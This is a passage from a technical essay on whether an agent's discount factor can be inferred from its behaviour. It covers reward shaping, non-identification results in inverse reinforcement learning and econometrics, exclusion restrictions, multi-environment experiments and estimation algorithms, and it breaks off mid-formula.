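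Initial Q-values can affect training in the same way as shaping rewards, even if the reward code contains no shaping. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts from Q-values based on the same potential. The two learners make the same updates throughout training, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. If the starting values are close to V*, an agent can act far-sightedly before it has learned anything about distant rewards. An observer of a half-trained agent therefore needs to know its initial values as well as its reward.

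### Every discount factor fits every softmax policy

The fork example started from a far-sighted planner and built a reward that a short-sighted agent could follow. Cao and colleagues prove a general result for softmax agents that needs no planner to start from. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, and any function v of the state. Exactly one reward then makes π the optimal softmax policy with v as its value function:

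r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s)

The proof begins by substituting this reward into the formula for an action's value, Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)]. The two terms in γ cancel, leaving Q(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s). Since v(s) is the same for every action in a state, it drops out of the softmax formula, and the agent's choice probabilities are exactly π.

The remaining step is to check that v is the value function. For a softmax agent with entropy bonuses, the value of a state is α log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/α). With the Q-values above, this equals v(s) + α log Σ_a π(a|s), which is v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the equation that a value function must satisfy. Cao and colleagues then show that the equation has only one solution. If there were two, the equation would limit the gap between them in every state to γ times the largest gap. Since γ is below 1, the largest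 gap must be zero.

With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k−1), because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The remaining n numbers are the values v(s), which the observer can choose freely. In an environment with 100 states and four actions, the policy fixes 300 of the 400 numbers in the reward and leaves 100 free, even if the observer already knows γ and α. At a given γ and α, any two rewards that fit the same softmax policy differ by potential-based shaping, because subtracting the formula for one reward from the formula for the other leaves only terms in the two functions v.

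If γ is unknown as well, setting v to zero everywhere reduces the formula to

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s)

γ no longer appears, so one and the same reward makes π optimal at every discount factor. The identified set for γ, meaning all the values that remain consistent with unlimited data, is the entire range from 0 to 1.

A softmax agent with γ = 0.95 and α = 0.1 enters a 13-step corridor 57% of the time. The formula gives a reward of −0.057 for entering, −0.084 for taking the small reward and 0 for everything else. The average reward at the fork is then −0.068, which the entropy bonus of +0.068 cancels, so the fork's total value is zero. Every other state's value is also zero, so γ has no effect on behavior. With these rewards, an agent with γ = 0 and an agent with γ = 0.999 would both enter the corridor 57% of the time.

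If an agent has discount factor γ and value function V, an observer can also explain its policy with any lower discount factor γ′ by adding (γ − γ′)E[V(s′)] to the reward. The added reward exactly offsets the lower weight on the future, so V stays the same. The addition is zero when γ′ = γ, and when γ′ = 0 the reward includes the whole discounted value of the future.

The ambiguity can remain even when episodes have a fixed number of steps. Cao and colleagues find that if the reward may vary from step to step, one can still choose v freely, and separately at each step.

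Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method, models the probability of a trajectory as rising exponentially with its total reward. In stochastic environments, Cao and colleagues interpret this as implicitly assuming that the value function is constant, and therefore that the agent is myopic. A reward learned this way can reproduce the behaviour, but it depends on an assumption about how far ahead the agent looks, so it gives no evidence about γ.

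Economists reached the non-identification result earlier, when John Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone cannot determine both the utility function and the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models. In 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that an econometrician can recover utilities only after fixing the discount factor, the distribution of the unobserved influences on choice, and the utility of a reference action. Identifying more than this requires outside information, such as exclusion restrictions or data from several agents who share a reward but have different discount factors or act in different environments, a case Cao and colleagues analyse.

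### When the shaping and the agent use different discount factors

Suppose the designers compute the shaping bonus with γ, but the agent acts on γ′. The bonus splits into two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − γ′)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is ordinary shaping at the agent's own discount factor, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. The rest acts as a real reward of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′) on every step. With γ = 0.99, γ′ = 0.95 and a potential of 10, this reward is 0.4 per step. An agent that could stay in such states forever would value this stream of rewards at 0.4/(1 − 0.95) = 8, which may easily exceed the rewards the designers cared about.

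This kind of mismatch can arise by accident. Designers often give the agent a bonus equal to the reduction in its distance to a goal. This bonus has the form Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential-based shaping for γ = 1. If they then train with γ′ = 0.99, each step's reward includes a leftover term of 0.01Φ(s′).

At the fork, it is possible to work out exactly how the leftover reward biases an estimate. Let the agent have γ′ = 0.95, and let the designers shape with γ = 0.99. Their potential is a fraction b of the correct value at γ = 0.99, so a corridor state k steps before a large reward R has Φ = bR × 0.99^k. Adding up the leftover rewards along the corridor gives a simple result. The agent weights the large reward by

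(1 − b) × 0.95^n + b × 0.99^n

This is an average of the weights the two discount factors would give. The table shows what an observer using the unshaped reward would conclude from the agent's choices. The last column shows the results of the same experiment with a large reward of 4.

| Fraction b | Longest wait for 2 | Estimated γ | Estimated 1/(1−γ) | Longest wait for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0.950 | 20 | 27 |
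| 0.25 | 18 | 0.963 | 27 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 0.975 | 40 | 73 |
| 0.75 | 45 | 0.985 | 66 | 109 |
| 1 | 68 | 0.990 | 99 | 137 |

The agent's own discount factor is 0.95 in every row. The observer recovers it when there is no shaping, but when the potential is perfect the observer recovers the designers' discount factor, and nothing in the behaviour reflects the agent's own.

Under constant discounting, the wait for 4 should be about double the wait for 2. The intermediate rows fail this test. With b = 0.5, the wait is 27 steps for 2 and 73 steps for 4. An observer might mistake this for hyperbolic discounting, because a mixture of two exponential curves has a similar shape. The first and last rows pass, so the test cannot detect a potential that is exactly right.

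The bias doesn't always make the agent look more patient. If the designers shape with a lower discount factor than the agent's own, (γ − γ′) is negative and a positive potential becomes a penalty on valuable states. The sign of Φ matters too. In a grid world that Klassen takes from Ng and colleagues, each move costs 1 and succeeds 80% of the time. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the remaining cost, so it equals −10 eight squares away. That experiment used γ = 1 for everything, so there was no mismatch, but an agent with γ′ = 0.95 and the same shaping would face an extra penalty of 0.5 on entering such a square, and less as it approached the goal. The penalty would push the agent to hurry, which an observer could read as patience or impatience depending on the agent's other options.

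### Assuming the wrong discount factor when inferring a reward

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume a value of γ. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) study what happens if that value is wrong. They consider exact planners and two kinds of softmax agent, one that plans for future entropy bonuses and one that does not. They call a model robust to an error if an observer with unlimited data would still infer a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one.

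Errors in the temperature are harmless for both softmax models, because they only multiply the inferred reward by a constant. But none of the models is robust to errors in γ if the agent's action affects the next state in at least one state of the environment.

Reward shaping that leaves an agent's behavior unchanged at one discount factor can change it at another. Skalse and Abate (2024) show this with a three-state example in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. From s₀, the agent can go straight to s₂ or pass through s₁ first. Suppose that, whatever the original rewards, we add 95 to the reward for the step into s₁ and subtract 100 from the reward for the step out of it. For an agent with γ = 0.95, the later loss of 100 is worth −95 at s₀, so the changes cancel. The agent behaves the same under both reward functions, and an observer who assumes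 γ = 0.95 cannot tell which one it has. At γ = 0.99, the later loss is worth −99, so the changes make the detour worse by 4. Scaling up both changes could make it worse by any amount, and reversing their signs would make it better.

The general proof in the 2023 paper uses the same idea. It places a potential X on a single state that the agent can visit more or less often depending on its policy. Shaping with γ₁ then changes a policy's return at γ₂ by (γ₁ − γ₂)X times the discounted number of entries into that state, plus a constant that is the same for all policies. If X is large enough, this term outweighs the rest of the return. At γ₁, the shaped reward predicts exactly the same behaviour as the original, so the observer can't detect the shaping.

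Skalse and Abate showed in 2024 that two nearly equal discount factors are not guaranteed to lead to similar policies. In 2023 they had suggested that such factors presumably would. The 2024 paper uses a distance between rewards that runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. Two unrelated rewards usually lie about 0.5 apart. If γ is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to lie less than 0.5 from the true one. For example, with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.989, shaping with a potential of 10,000 does not fully cancel and leaves a reward of 10 per step.

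Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even when an observer infers the reward using the correct discount factor γ, two rewards can fit the observed behaviour equally well but rank policies in almost opposite order at a different γ. A reward learned from a short-horizon agent may therefore be unsuitable for training a longer-horizon one.

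The same invariance defeats an obvious two-step method for estimating γ, in which the observer infers a reward using a provisional discount factor and then estimates γ with that reward. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 crosses a 50-step corridor for a reward of 2 instead of taking an immediate reward of 1, and the observer assumes γ = 0.95. The observer will infer that the reward at the far end is at least 13, since 13 × 0.95^50 is about 1. With that reward, γ = 0.95 fits the agent's choice perfectly. If the inferred reward can differ freely between states, the observer can never use the second step to reject the value assumed in the first.

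All these results concern the worst case. They show that a misleading reward exists, without showing that an agent is likely to have one or that a sensible algorithm would choose it. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* states this limitation and suggests that restricting the possible rewards might remove some of the bad cases.

### Does simplicity rule out the misleading rewards?

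One could object that the alternative rewards are contrived. "1 now or 2 later" is a short description that covers corridors of every length. A reward function that assigns 1 − max(1, 2 × 0.99^n) to the small prize and adjusts every other reward to match looks designed to fool an observer. Perhaps the observer should choose the simplest reward function that fits and infer γ from it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that simplicity alone does not lead to the intended answer. They describe an agent as a pair made up of a reward and a planner that turns rewards into behaviour, and measure the pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the agent's policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. Some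 strange pairs are almost as simple as this limit allows. One combines a greedy planner, which maximises only the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else.

That greedy planner is an agent with γ = 0. On their argument, one of the simplest explanations of any behaviour is therefore that the agent has no foresight and likes doing exactly what it does. Changing the payments to 0 for following the policy and −1 for departing from it makes the reward fit every γ, since an agent that always follows the policy never loses anything. (With payments of 1 and 0, a patient agent might prolong an episode to collect more of them.)

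In the fork example, the intended explanation is not clearly shorter than the alternative. For a single decision to wait in a 50-step corridor, "this agent likes waiting" is shorter than an explanation with two rewards and a discount factor. Even when the record covers 200 corridor lengths, "this agent likes waiting for up to 68 steps" is about as short as "this agent wants 2 rather than 1 and has γ = 0.99".

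Armstrong and Mindermann's result depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and they acknowledge that in some artificial languages the intended pair would be the simplest. They also allow very odd planners, including one that minimises its reward and one that ignores it. An observer estimating γ has usually ruled those out by assuming an exact or softmax planner, but that assumption still allows the greedy planner, which is the one that matters for γ.

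An observer can restrict the reward by assumption, for example by allowing rewards only at the ends of corridors. Such restrictions help, but one that is too strong can make γ impossible to infer. Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper considers rewards that are non-zero on only a single transition. The paper's negative result does not apply in this case, and an observer could infer the reward without knowing γ. But this is because γ no longer affects which policies are optimal, so the observer could not infer γ from the agent's optimal behaviour.

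More data from the same environment can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same behavior. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates this with scientific theories: if two theories make identical predictions, no observation changes their relative probability. The same holds for "γ = 0.99 with the original reward" and "γ = 0 with the shaped reward". An observer who starts out thinking the far-sighted explanation is ten times as likely should still think so after a million trajectories. The estimate of γ then comes from the observer's prior belief about rewards, and its accuracy depends on that belief.

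The two explanations can predict different behavior once the environment changes. Suppose someone shortens a 100-step corridor to five steps. A planner with γ = 0.99 that knows about the change will now wait for the larger prize. An agent with γ = 0 that still follows the old shaped reward will take the small prize, because entering the corridor still gives it a reward of −0.27. Choosing an explanation because its reward is simpler therefore means guessing which of these the agent would do.

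### Training rewards that already contain long-run values

Designers also have good reasons to give an agent such a reward, although the objection from simplicity assumes that nobody would. Klassen notes that setting Φ = V* makes the optimal value zero in every state, which makes learning easy, so trying to approximate V* might give a good potential. In one experiment in the lecture, the agent has to visit numbered flags in a grid in the right order before reaching the goal. The potential estimates each state's value from the number of flags still to collect. The agent needs less foresight when this estimate is more accurate.

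Ching-An Cheng, Andrey Kolobov and Adith Swaminathan extended this idea in 2021 with a method called heuristic-guided reinforcement learning. The designer supplies a heuristic h, a guess at the long-run value of each state, perhaps learned from earlier data. The method lowers the training discount from γ to γ′ and adds (γ − γ′)E[h(s′)] to the reward. If h equals the true value function V*, the added reward exactly makes up for the lower discount, as described above, and the agent learns the best policy for the original γ while training with γ′. An observer who knew only the original reward would estimate γ, while one who read the training discount from the code would report γ′. Each would be correct for the reward function it goes with, but with γ = 0.99 and γ′ = 0.5 they imply horizons of 100 steps and two.

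Language models have been trained with a similar kind of reward. When a model solves a mathematics problem in many steps, the simplest reward comes only at the end and depends on whether the answer is correct. In 2024, Amrith Setlur and colleagues proposed also rewarding each step for progress, measured by how much the step changes the chance that a separate model, called the prover, will go on to reach a correct answer. This change is the step's advantage under the prover's policy, so the reward for each step already includes a forecast of the final outcome.

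In a made-up example, a model partway through a solution has a 30% chance of success. It can write a lemma, which raises the chance to 60% but delays the answer by 40 steps, or guess at once, with a 40% chance of being right. If an observer assumes that only the final answer is rewarded, the lemma is worth 0.6γ^40 and the guess 0.4. The observer would then conclude that a model that writes the lemma has γ above 0.9899, which is a horizon of at least 99 steps. But if the model is rewarded only for increases in its chance of success, the lemma earns 0.3 immediately and the guess earns 0.1, so even a model with γ = 0 would write the lemma.

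These progress rewards are closely related to shaping. When each step determines the next state, as it does when adding text to a solution, progress is the prover's chance of success after the step minus its chance before. When these differences are summed without discounting over a whole solution, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the final result minus the chance at the start. With γ = 1, a progress reward therefore favours the same policies as a reward for the final answer. With γ = 0, the agent takes the step that most improves the prover's chance of success. This can be worse than the best policy if the prover would often fail from a state where the agent could succeed. The problem doesn't arise at the fork, because the corridor offers no later choices and even a poor prover ranks the two actions correctly.

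Such shortfalls give an observer some evidence about the agent's horizon and rewards. If an agent repeatedly passes up plans that it could complete but the prover could not, a short horizon with progress rewards explains its choices better than a long horizon with a reward for the final answer. To compare these explanations, the observer needs the prover's values as well as the agent's trajectories.

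## Assumptions and experiments that identify the discount factor

When the observer knows nothing about the reward, every γ can explain a softmax agent's behaviour, but fairly modest outside knowledge can change this. In *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) compare the number of equations with the number of unknowns and find that the observer needs at least n + 1 facts about the reward in an environment with n states. Knowing the reward for one action in every state supplies n of them. The last can simply be that two situations give the same immediate reward and differ only in what follows.

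Economists call this last kind of assumption an exclusion restriction, because it excludes from the current reward something that affects the agent's prospects. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) discusses an example from an American drug insurance plan. Patients paid 25% of the cost of their prescriptions while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and 100% between $2,510 and $5,726. A prescription cost a patient the same at $1,000 of spending as at $2,400, but at $2,400 the patient was closer to paying the full price. Patients who ignored the future would buy as readily at both levels, while those who looked ahead would start to economise before they reached the threshold.

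### An equation with γ as the only unknown

Abbring and Daljord turn the restriction into an equation that an observer can solve for γ. Let o be a reference action that gives the same reward in every state. We can set that reward to zero because adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the agent's choices. Let a be another action whose reward is equal in two states, x and y. The derivation for a softmax agent takes four steps.

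1. Measure what each state offers beyond o. The softmax formula gives V(s) − Q(s,o) = αm(s), where m(s) = −log π(o|s). If the agent almost always takes o, m(s) is close to zero. The more rarely it takes o, the more it gains from having other options.
2. Work out the value of each state. Because o pays nothing, Q(s,o) is γ times the expected value of the next state. Substituting this repeatedly gives V(s) = αM(s), where M(s) = m(s) + γE[m(s₁)] + γ²E[m(s₂)] + …, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent would pass through if it took o at every step. The recorded choices and transitions supply everything in M except γ.
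3. Compare a with o in a single state. This gives α log[π(a|s)/π(o|s)] = r(s,a) + γαF(s), where F(s) = E[M(s′)|s,a] − E[M(s′)|s,o] is the improvement in the agent's prospects from taking a instead of o.
4. Subtract the equation for y from the equation for x. The equal rewards cancel, and so does the temperature α.

The result is the moment condition:

log[π(a|x)/π(o|x)] − log[π(a|y)/π(o|y)] = γ[F(x) − F(y)]

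The left side measures how much more strongly the agent favours a in x than in y. On the right, F(x) − F(y) measures how much more a improves the agent's prospects in x than in y, and γ is the weight the agent gives to that difference. Once the reward of o is fixed, exactly one reward function fits the behaviour at each γ. The exclusion restriction then rules out every γ whose reward function assigns a different reward to action a in x than in y.

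The equation is simplest when o ends the episode. Suppose a corridor has an exit at every step, and leaving always gives the same reward. Continuing takes the agent from x to x′, where it leaves 10% of the time, and from y to y′, where it leaves 50% of the time. Then m is 2.30 at x′ and 0.69 at y′, a difference of 1.61. If the agent continues 82.2% of the time at x and 50% at y, its log-odds of continuing differ by 1.53, so γ = 1.53/1.61 = 0.95.

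The later exits are essential because the corridor in the original fork offers no choices, so the agent's behaviour there doesn't show how much it values what lies ahead. An observer who doesn't know the corridor's rewards then has nothing to compare with the choice at the entrance.

This estimate is also very sensitive to errors in the measured rate at which the agent goes on at x. With a rate of 82%, the equation gives a horizon 1/(1−γ) of 17 steps, but with 83% it gives 68 steps. At 84%, γ would have to be 1.03, which the model doesn't allow.

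The assumption that the exit o gives the same reward in every state deserves as much scrutiny as the one about x and y. Potential-based shaping usually breaks it, because the bonus changes the reward for o from state to state. If designers shaped the reward without telling the observer, the observer may wrongly treat the agent's reward for o as constant.

### How many values of γ remain

The moment condition can have several solutions, because F also depends on γ. Abbring and Daljord prove that the identified set is discrete, with only finitely many values below any limit short of 1, such as 0.999. The proof treats the difference between the condition's two sides as a power series in γ. Unless this series is zero everywhere, its zeros can accumulate only at 1. To rule out that case, they assume either that the agent's choices differ between x and y or that the prospects differ in a way that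 would matter to an almost myopic agent.

In the first example, with three states and two actions, the agent takes action a 50% of the time in state x and 49% of the time in state y, a difference in log-odds of 0.04. Both γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 satisfy the equation, because the difference in prospects is about 0.118 at γ = 0.34 and about 0.042 at γ = 0.95, and multiplying each difference by its γ gives 0.04. These values of γ correspond to horizons of 1.5 and 20 steps, and more data of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

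An older restriction, from Magnac and Thesmar, makes the equation linear in γ and gives a single answer of 0.31 for the same data. However, it requires the difference in value between taking a then o and taking o twice, with free choice afterward in both cases, to be the same in two states. Abbring and Daljord object that this comparison has no natural meaning in most applications and is hard to check. An observer can more easily argue that two states give the same immediate reward.

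The number of solutions is limited when the effects of a choice wear off, a property called finite dependence. Suppose the agent takes either a or o, and then takes o for ρ more steps. If both choices give the same probability of ending up in each state, and this holds from both x and y, all later terms in F cancel. The equation is then a polynomial in γ of degree at most ρ, so at most ρ values of γ solve it.

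With ρ = 1 there is only one solution. Stopping problems have ρ = 1 because nothing follows once the agent stops. So do renewal problems, such as the one in John Rust's study of when a bus manager replaces engines. A new engine resets the mileage to zero, so the choice in the previous period no longer matters. But the choice must still affect the future. In a model of firms entering and leaving a market, Abbring and Daljord show that if entry and exit are free, firms can maximise each period's profit separately, and their choices carry no information about γ.

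An observer can also identify a single value of γ if the agent knows how many steps remain in an episode and its rewards don't depend on the time step. At the last step, there are no future rewards, so the agent's choices reveal its immediate rewards up to the temperature. One step earlier, the immediate rewards in the same state are unchanged, but the choices also depend on future rewards. Any change in the agent's log-odds between the two steps is therefore γ times the difference in expected future value between the actions, which the observer can calculate from the choices at the last step. More generally, if the comparison uses a state k steps before the end, at most k values of γ remain possible.

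Observers can also combine restrictions. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, one pair of states allows γ = 0.17 or 0.90 and another allows 0.07 or 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. Abbring and Daljord then add errors to the choice probabilities that are too small to show at two decimal places. The solutions become 0.16 and 0.91 for one pair and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other, with no value in common. Allowing some tolerance for error leaves two ranges, 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.79 to 0.91. An observer who reported only the best-fitting value could easily choose one in the wrong range.

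If no γ from 0 up to 1 solves the equation, even after allowing for sampling error, at least one assumption is false. But the equation can still have a solution when a restriction is false, and in that case the data contain no sign of the error.

Such restrictions are less useful for agents that do not discount at a constant rate. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) add a parameter for present bias, an extra discount on all future rewards, and assume that the agent foresees its own changes of mind. They find that the data usually determine both this parameter and the discount factor in principle, but that precise estimates are difficult. Present bias appears mainly in preference reversals, which comparisons between states with equal immediate rewards capture poorly.

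### Knowing only the shape of the reward

An observer who can't name two states with equal rewards may still know something about the reward's shape. Hao and colleagues show how to use this knowledge. For each candidate γ, the observer works out the reward function that fits the agent's choices and checks whether its shape matches what they know.

Some assumptions about the reward function's shape give equations that the rewards must satisfy. For example, if a firm's profit before fixed costs doubles when its market doubles, the rewards at three market sizes must lie on a straight line. Economists call this proportional scaling homogeneity. Each such equation becomes a polynomial equation in γ of degree at most n, the number of states. Unless the polynomial is zero everywhere, it has at most n roots. One of them is always γ = 1, which the model excludes, so at most n − 1 values remain.

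Other assumptions about the reward's shape give inequalities, which usually leave a range of values for γ. For example, the reward might never fall as some quantity rises (monotonicity), or each additional unit might add no more reward than the one before (concavity). In a simulated market-entry model with a true γ of 0.95, inequalities of this sort narrowed γ to between 0.939 and 0.972, or a horizon of 16 to 36 steps, while homogeneity alone gave exactly 0.95.

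Hao and colleagues also relax the assumption that the observer knows the reward of a reference action. In another entry model, the observer knows a firm's operating profit but not its fixed costs, its entry costs or what it recovers on leaving. The observer also knows that these amounts don't depend on the conditions that change operating profit, and that a firm that stays out earns nothing. This is enough to make 0.95 the only common solution of the polynomials, even though the observer still can't work out all the costs.

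Hao and colleagues apply their method to real data on farmers in Story County, Iowa. Planting corn two years running brings in revenue now but depletes the soil, while soybeans add nitrogen that helps the next crop. The choice therefore depends on how much a farmer cares about later harvests. Satellite records show which crop grew on each of 583,390 small plots from 2010 to 2023, and the researchers model the choices from 2012 onwards. They sort the plots statistically into three types, each with its own reward and γ, and group the years by whether market conditions made repeated corn a poor, middling or good prospect. They set the reward for soybeans to zero and require that the reward for planting corn after corn never falls as the market improves.

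For plots where farmers plant corn after corn about 40% of the time, this gives a γ between 0.681 and 0.848, a horizon of roughly three to seven years. The lower limit comes from the change between middling and good markets, when the share of these plots with repeated corn falls from 43.1% to 41.6%. A farmer with no foresight would respond only to the current reward, which by assumption does not fall. So the farmer must care about the future, where the estimated loss from repeating corn is larger in good years. The upper limit comes from the change between poor and middling years, when repeated corn becomes more common and the future loss from it shrinks. If γ were too high, the smaller loss would more than explain the increase, and the current reward would have to fall, which the assumption rules out.

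The lower limit thus depends on a difference of 1.5 percentage points, and the interval changes a lot with the choices made in the analysis. Two simpler ways of grouping the plots gave ranges of 0 to 0.954 and 0 to 0.771. Without statistical smoothing of the market data, which cover only 16 year-to-year changes, the range was 0.459 to 0.629, entirely outside the main interval. For plots where farmers almost always rotate crops, no γ satisfied the assumption, so Hao and colleagues conclude that it fails for that type. They report no confidence intervals. The study demonstrates the method well, but its estimates are weak evidence about how patient Iowa farmers are.

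### Learning from several environments

Economists mostly have to rely on naturally occurring variation, but someone studying a trained agent can often change the environment and observe the agent again. Most research on this approach aims to recover the reward rather than γ.

Cao and colleagues show that a second set of observations can help determine the n state values that a single softmax policy leaves free. Suppose two agents share a reward function but have different, known discount factors, or act in environments with different transition probabilities. Both policies must lead to the same reward function, which gives nk equations for 2n unknown values when each state has k actions. If the two situations differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect the agents' choices. They warn that nearly redundant equations, which discount factors of 0.99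 and 0.989 would probably produce, can greatly magnify errors in the estimated policies.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) defines "differ enough" as a condition that an observer can check. A matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors must have rank 2n − 1. When only the discount factor differs, the condition depends only on the environment. Suppose each state is assigned a number. If all actions lead to the same expected number only when every state has the same number, any two different discount factors are enough. A 100-square grid passed this test, as did a pair of grids with the same γ of 0.9 but different amounts of randomness in the agent's movements.

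The condition fails if some part of the state evolves on its own, like the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that observing more agents can then never reveal the full reward. For example, an agent might enjoy windy days, but its choices won't show this because it can't affect the wind. The missing part of the reward may not matter for prediction. In a grid with wind, observing agents under four different wind patterns was enough to predict the best policy under others.

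Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the experimenter choose the environments. They separate ambiguity that no experiment can remove, such as the units of reward, from ambiguity that remains only because the agent hasn't faced a choice that would resolve it. If the agent plans exactly and its rewards depend only on the state, an experimenter who can impose any transition probabilities can remove the second kind with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. When only certain environments are available, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best possible sequence of experiments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity, in order to generalise to new ones.

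*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) chooses each environment according to what the observer still doesn't know. It selects the one where the best policy under the observer's current beliefs would earn the least reward, on average, relative to policies optimal for the true reward. In a maze with three goals, an expert who always starts in the same place always goes to the nearest goal, so the observer never learns about the others. Redesigning the maze between demonstrations allowed the observer to locate all three goals and most of the dangerous squares in three rounds.

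Cao et al., Rolland et al., Amin and Singh, and Kleine Buening et al. all assume that the observer knows γ, but their setting also offers a way to test a candidate γ. If an agent has the same unknown γ and the same reward in two environments, each with 100 states and four actions per state, its two policies together give 400 equations. For any candidate γ there are 200 unknown values, and one combination of them only shifts the reward by a constant, so at most 199 matter. That leaves at least 201 equations as checks, and a wrong γ will usually fail some of them. Even with two actions per state, at least one check remains. To estimate γ, an experimenter would look for environments where the remaining candidates predict different choices, rather than those where uncertainty about the reward causes the largest loss.

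### Testing a trained agent

To apply an exclusion restriction to a trained agent, an experimenter can build two doors, x and y. In each trial the agent stands before one of them and can either enter or leave for a fixed payment. Behind each door is a corridor that takes n steps and offers no choices. The corridors are identical, but door x leads to room x′ and door y to room y′. In each room the agent can again leave for a fixed payment or go on, and x′ has better prospects. Whatever the agent gains or loses in the corridors is the same for both doors, so it cancels:

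difference in log-odds of entering = γⁿ[m(x′) − m(y′)]

Here m is minus the logarithm of the probability of leaving the room. With n = 1 this is the earlier example, where a change of one percentage point moved the estimated horizon from 17 steps to 68. Longer corridors give much more precise estimates, because the effect of γ builds up with each step. If γ = 0.95, the agent leaves the rooms 10% and 50% of the time, as before, and we observe 1,000 choices at each door and in each room, the standard error of the estimate of γ is about 0.09 for n = 1 but only 0.008 for n = 20. If the corridors are far too long, though, the agent will hardly care which room it reaches, because γⁿ is only about 0.00004 at 200 steps.

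The restriction is credible only if the agent has learned where each door leads and its learned goal treats the doors and corridors alike. The learned goal may favor one door or corridor even if the programmed reward does not. For example, an agent that often found rewards near blue doors in training may have come to value blue doors themselves. Leaving must also be worth the same to the agent at both doors and in both rooms.

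The table shows how violating these conditions would distort the estimate for an agent with γ = 0.95, whose true horizon is 20 steps. In the second row, the agent is only 80% confident in what it knows about the doors, and otherwise expects the same from both. In the last two rows, it has a slight preference for one door, worth 0.05 times the temperature, which would change its probability of entering by only about one percentage point.

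| What the agent is like | Estimated horizon, n = 1 | Estimated horizon, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 20 | 20 |
| 80% confident about the doors | 4 | 17 |
| Slightly prefers door x | 53 | 22 |
| Slightly prefers door y | 12 | 18 |

An agent that doesn't understand the doors at all would enter both equally often. The observer would then estimate γ = 0, however far-sighted the agent was.

The experimenter can cancel the effect of a fixed bias toward one door by swapping the rooms and repeating the test. The bias adds the same amount to the difference between doors x and y in both tests, while the effect of the rooms changes sign. Half the difference between the two results therefore gives the effect of the rooms without the bias.

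Using two corridor lengths can correct for the agent's doubt, which swapping can't do because doubt weakens the response in both arrangements. In the example with 80% confidence, the difference in log-odds is 0.996 when the corridors take 5 steps and 0.357 when they take 25. The ratio, 0.358, equals γ²⁰, so γ = 0.95. The agent's confidence and the difference between the rooms both cancel in the ratio, so the rooms no longer need to offer choices. However, the agent must be equally confident at both lengths, because doubt that builds up with every step lowers the estimate of γ.

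A learned goal that already includes long-run values is harder to handle, because the two doors no longer have equal immediate rewards. An agent that learned from advantages at γ = 0.99 could produce an estimate of 0.99 at every corridor length without any foresight. Swapping the rooms after training would reveal this if the agent preferred a particular door, but not if it preferred something that moves with the room, such as a visible prize.

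The experimenter therefore has to decide whether to let the agent train in the new arrangement. Without further training, a far-sighted agent may keep acting on what it learned about the old arrangement and appear short-sighted. With further training, the agent is more likely to understand the doors, but it may also start to value the better door for its own sake.

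## Algorithms that estimate the reward and the discount factor together

The economists' restrictions rule out wrong values of γ by comparing particular states. Machine-learning methods more often search over many combinations of reward and γ and keep the one that scores best on the recorded behaviour. This search always returns a value of γ, even if the data can't distinguish one value from another, so we need to know what the score measures before we can interpret the result.

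Most of these methods let the reward depend only on the state, not the action. But if the observer allows any reward for reaching each state, every γ still fits a single softmax agent whose policy stays the same over time. This is because the extra reward that offsets a change from γ to γ′, (γ − γ′)V(s′), depends only on the state the agent reaches. To narrow down γ, the observer needs a tighter limit on the reward or data from more agents.

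### One agent and a likelihood to climb

*Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Giwa and Lee, 2021) restricts the reward to a weighted sum of known state features, θ·φ(s), with unknown weights θ. The features φ(s) might record the colours of nearby objects. The algorithm takes the features, the transition probabilities and a set of trajectories of limited length, and returns θ and γ.

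The method is a version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning that discounts rewards, so the probability of a trajectory τ is

p(τ) = exp(U(τ))/Z, where U(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ θ·φ(sₜ)

Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The temperature α doesn't appear, because doubling every weight has the same effect as halving α. The objective is the log-likelihood, which is the average of U over the recorded trajectories minus log Z.

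To climb it, the algorithm compares two averages at every step t. One is the average feature vector in the recorded trajectories, φ̂ₜ, and the other is the average that the model predicts at the current θ and γ, φ̄ₜ. The two gradients are

gradient in θ = Σₜ γᵗ (φ̂ₜ − φ̄ₜ)

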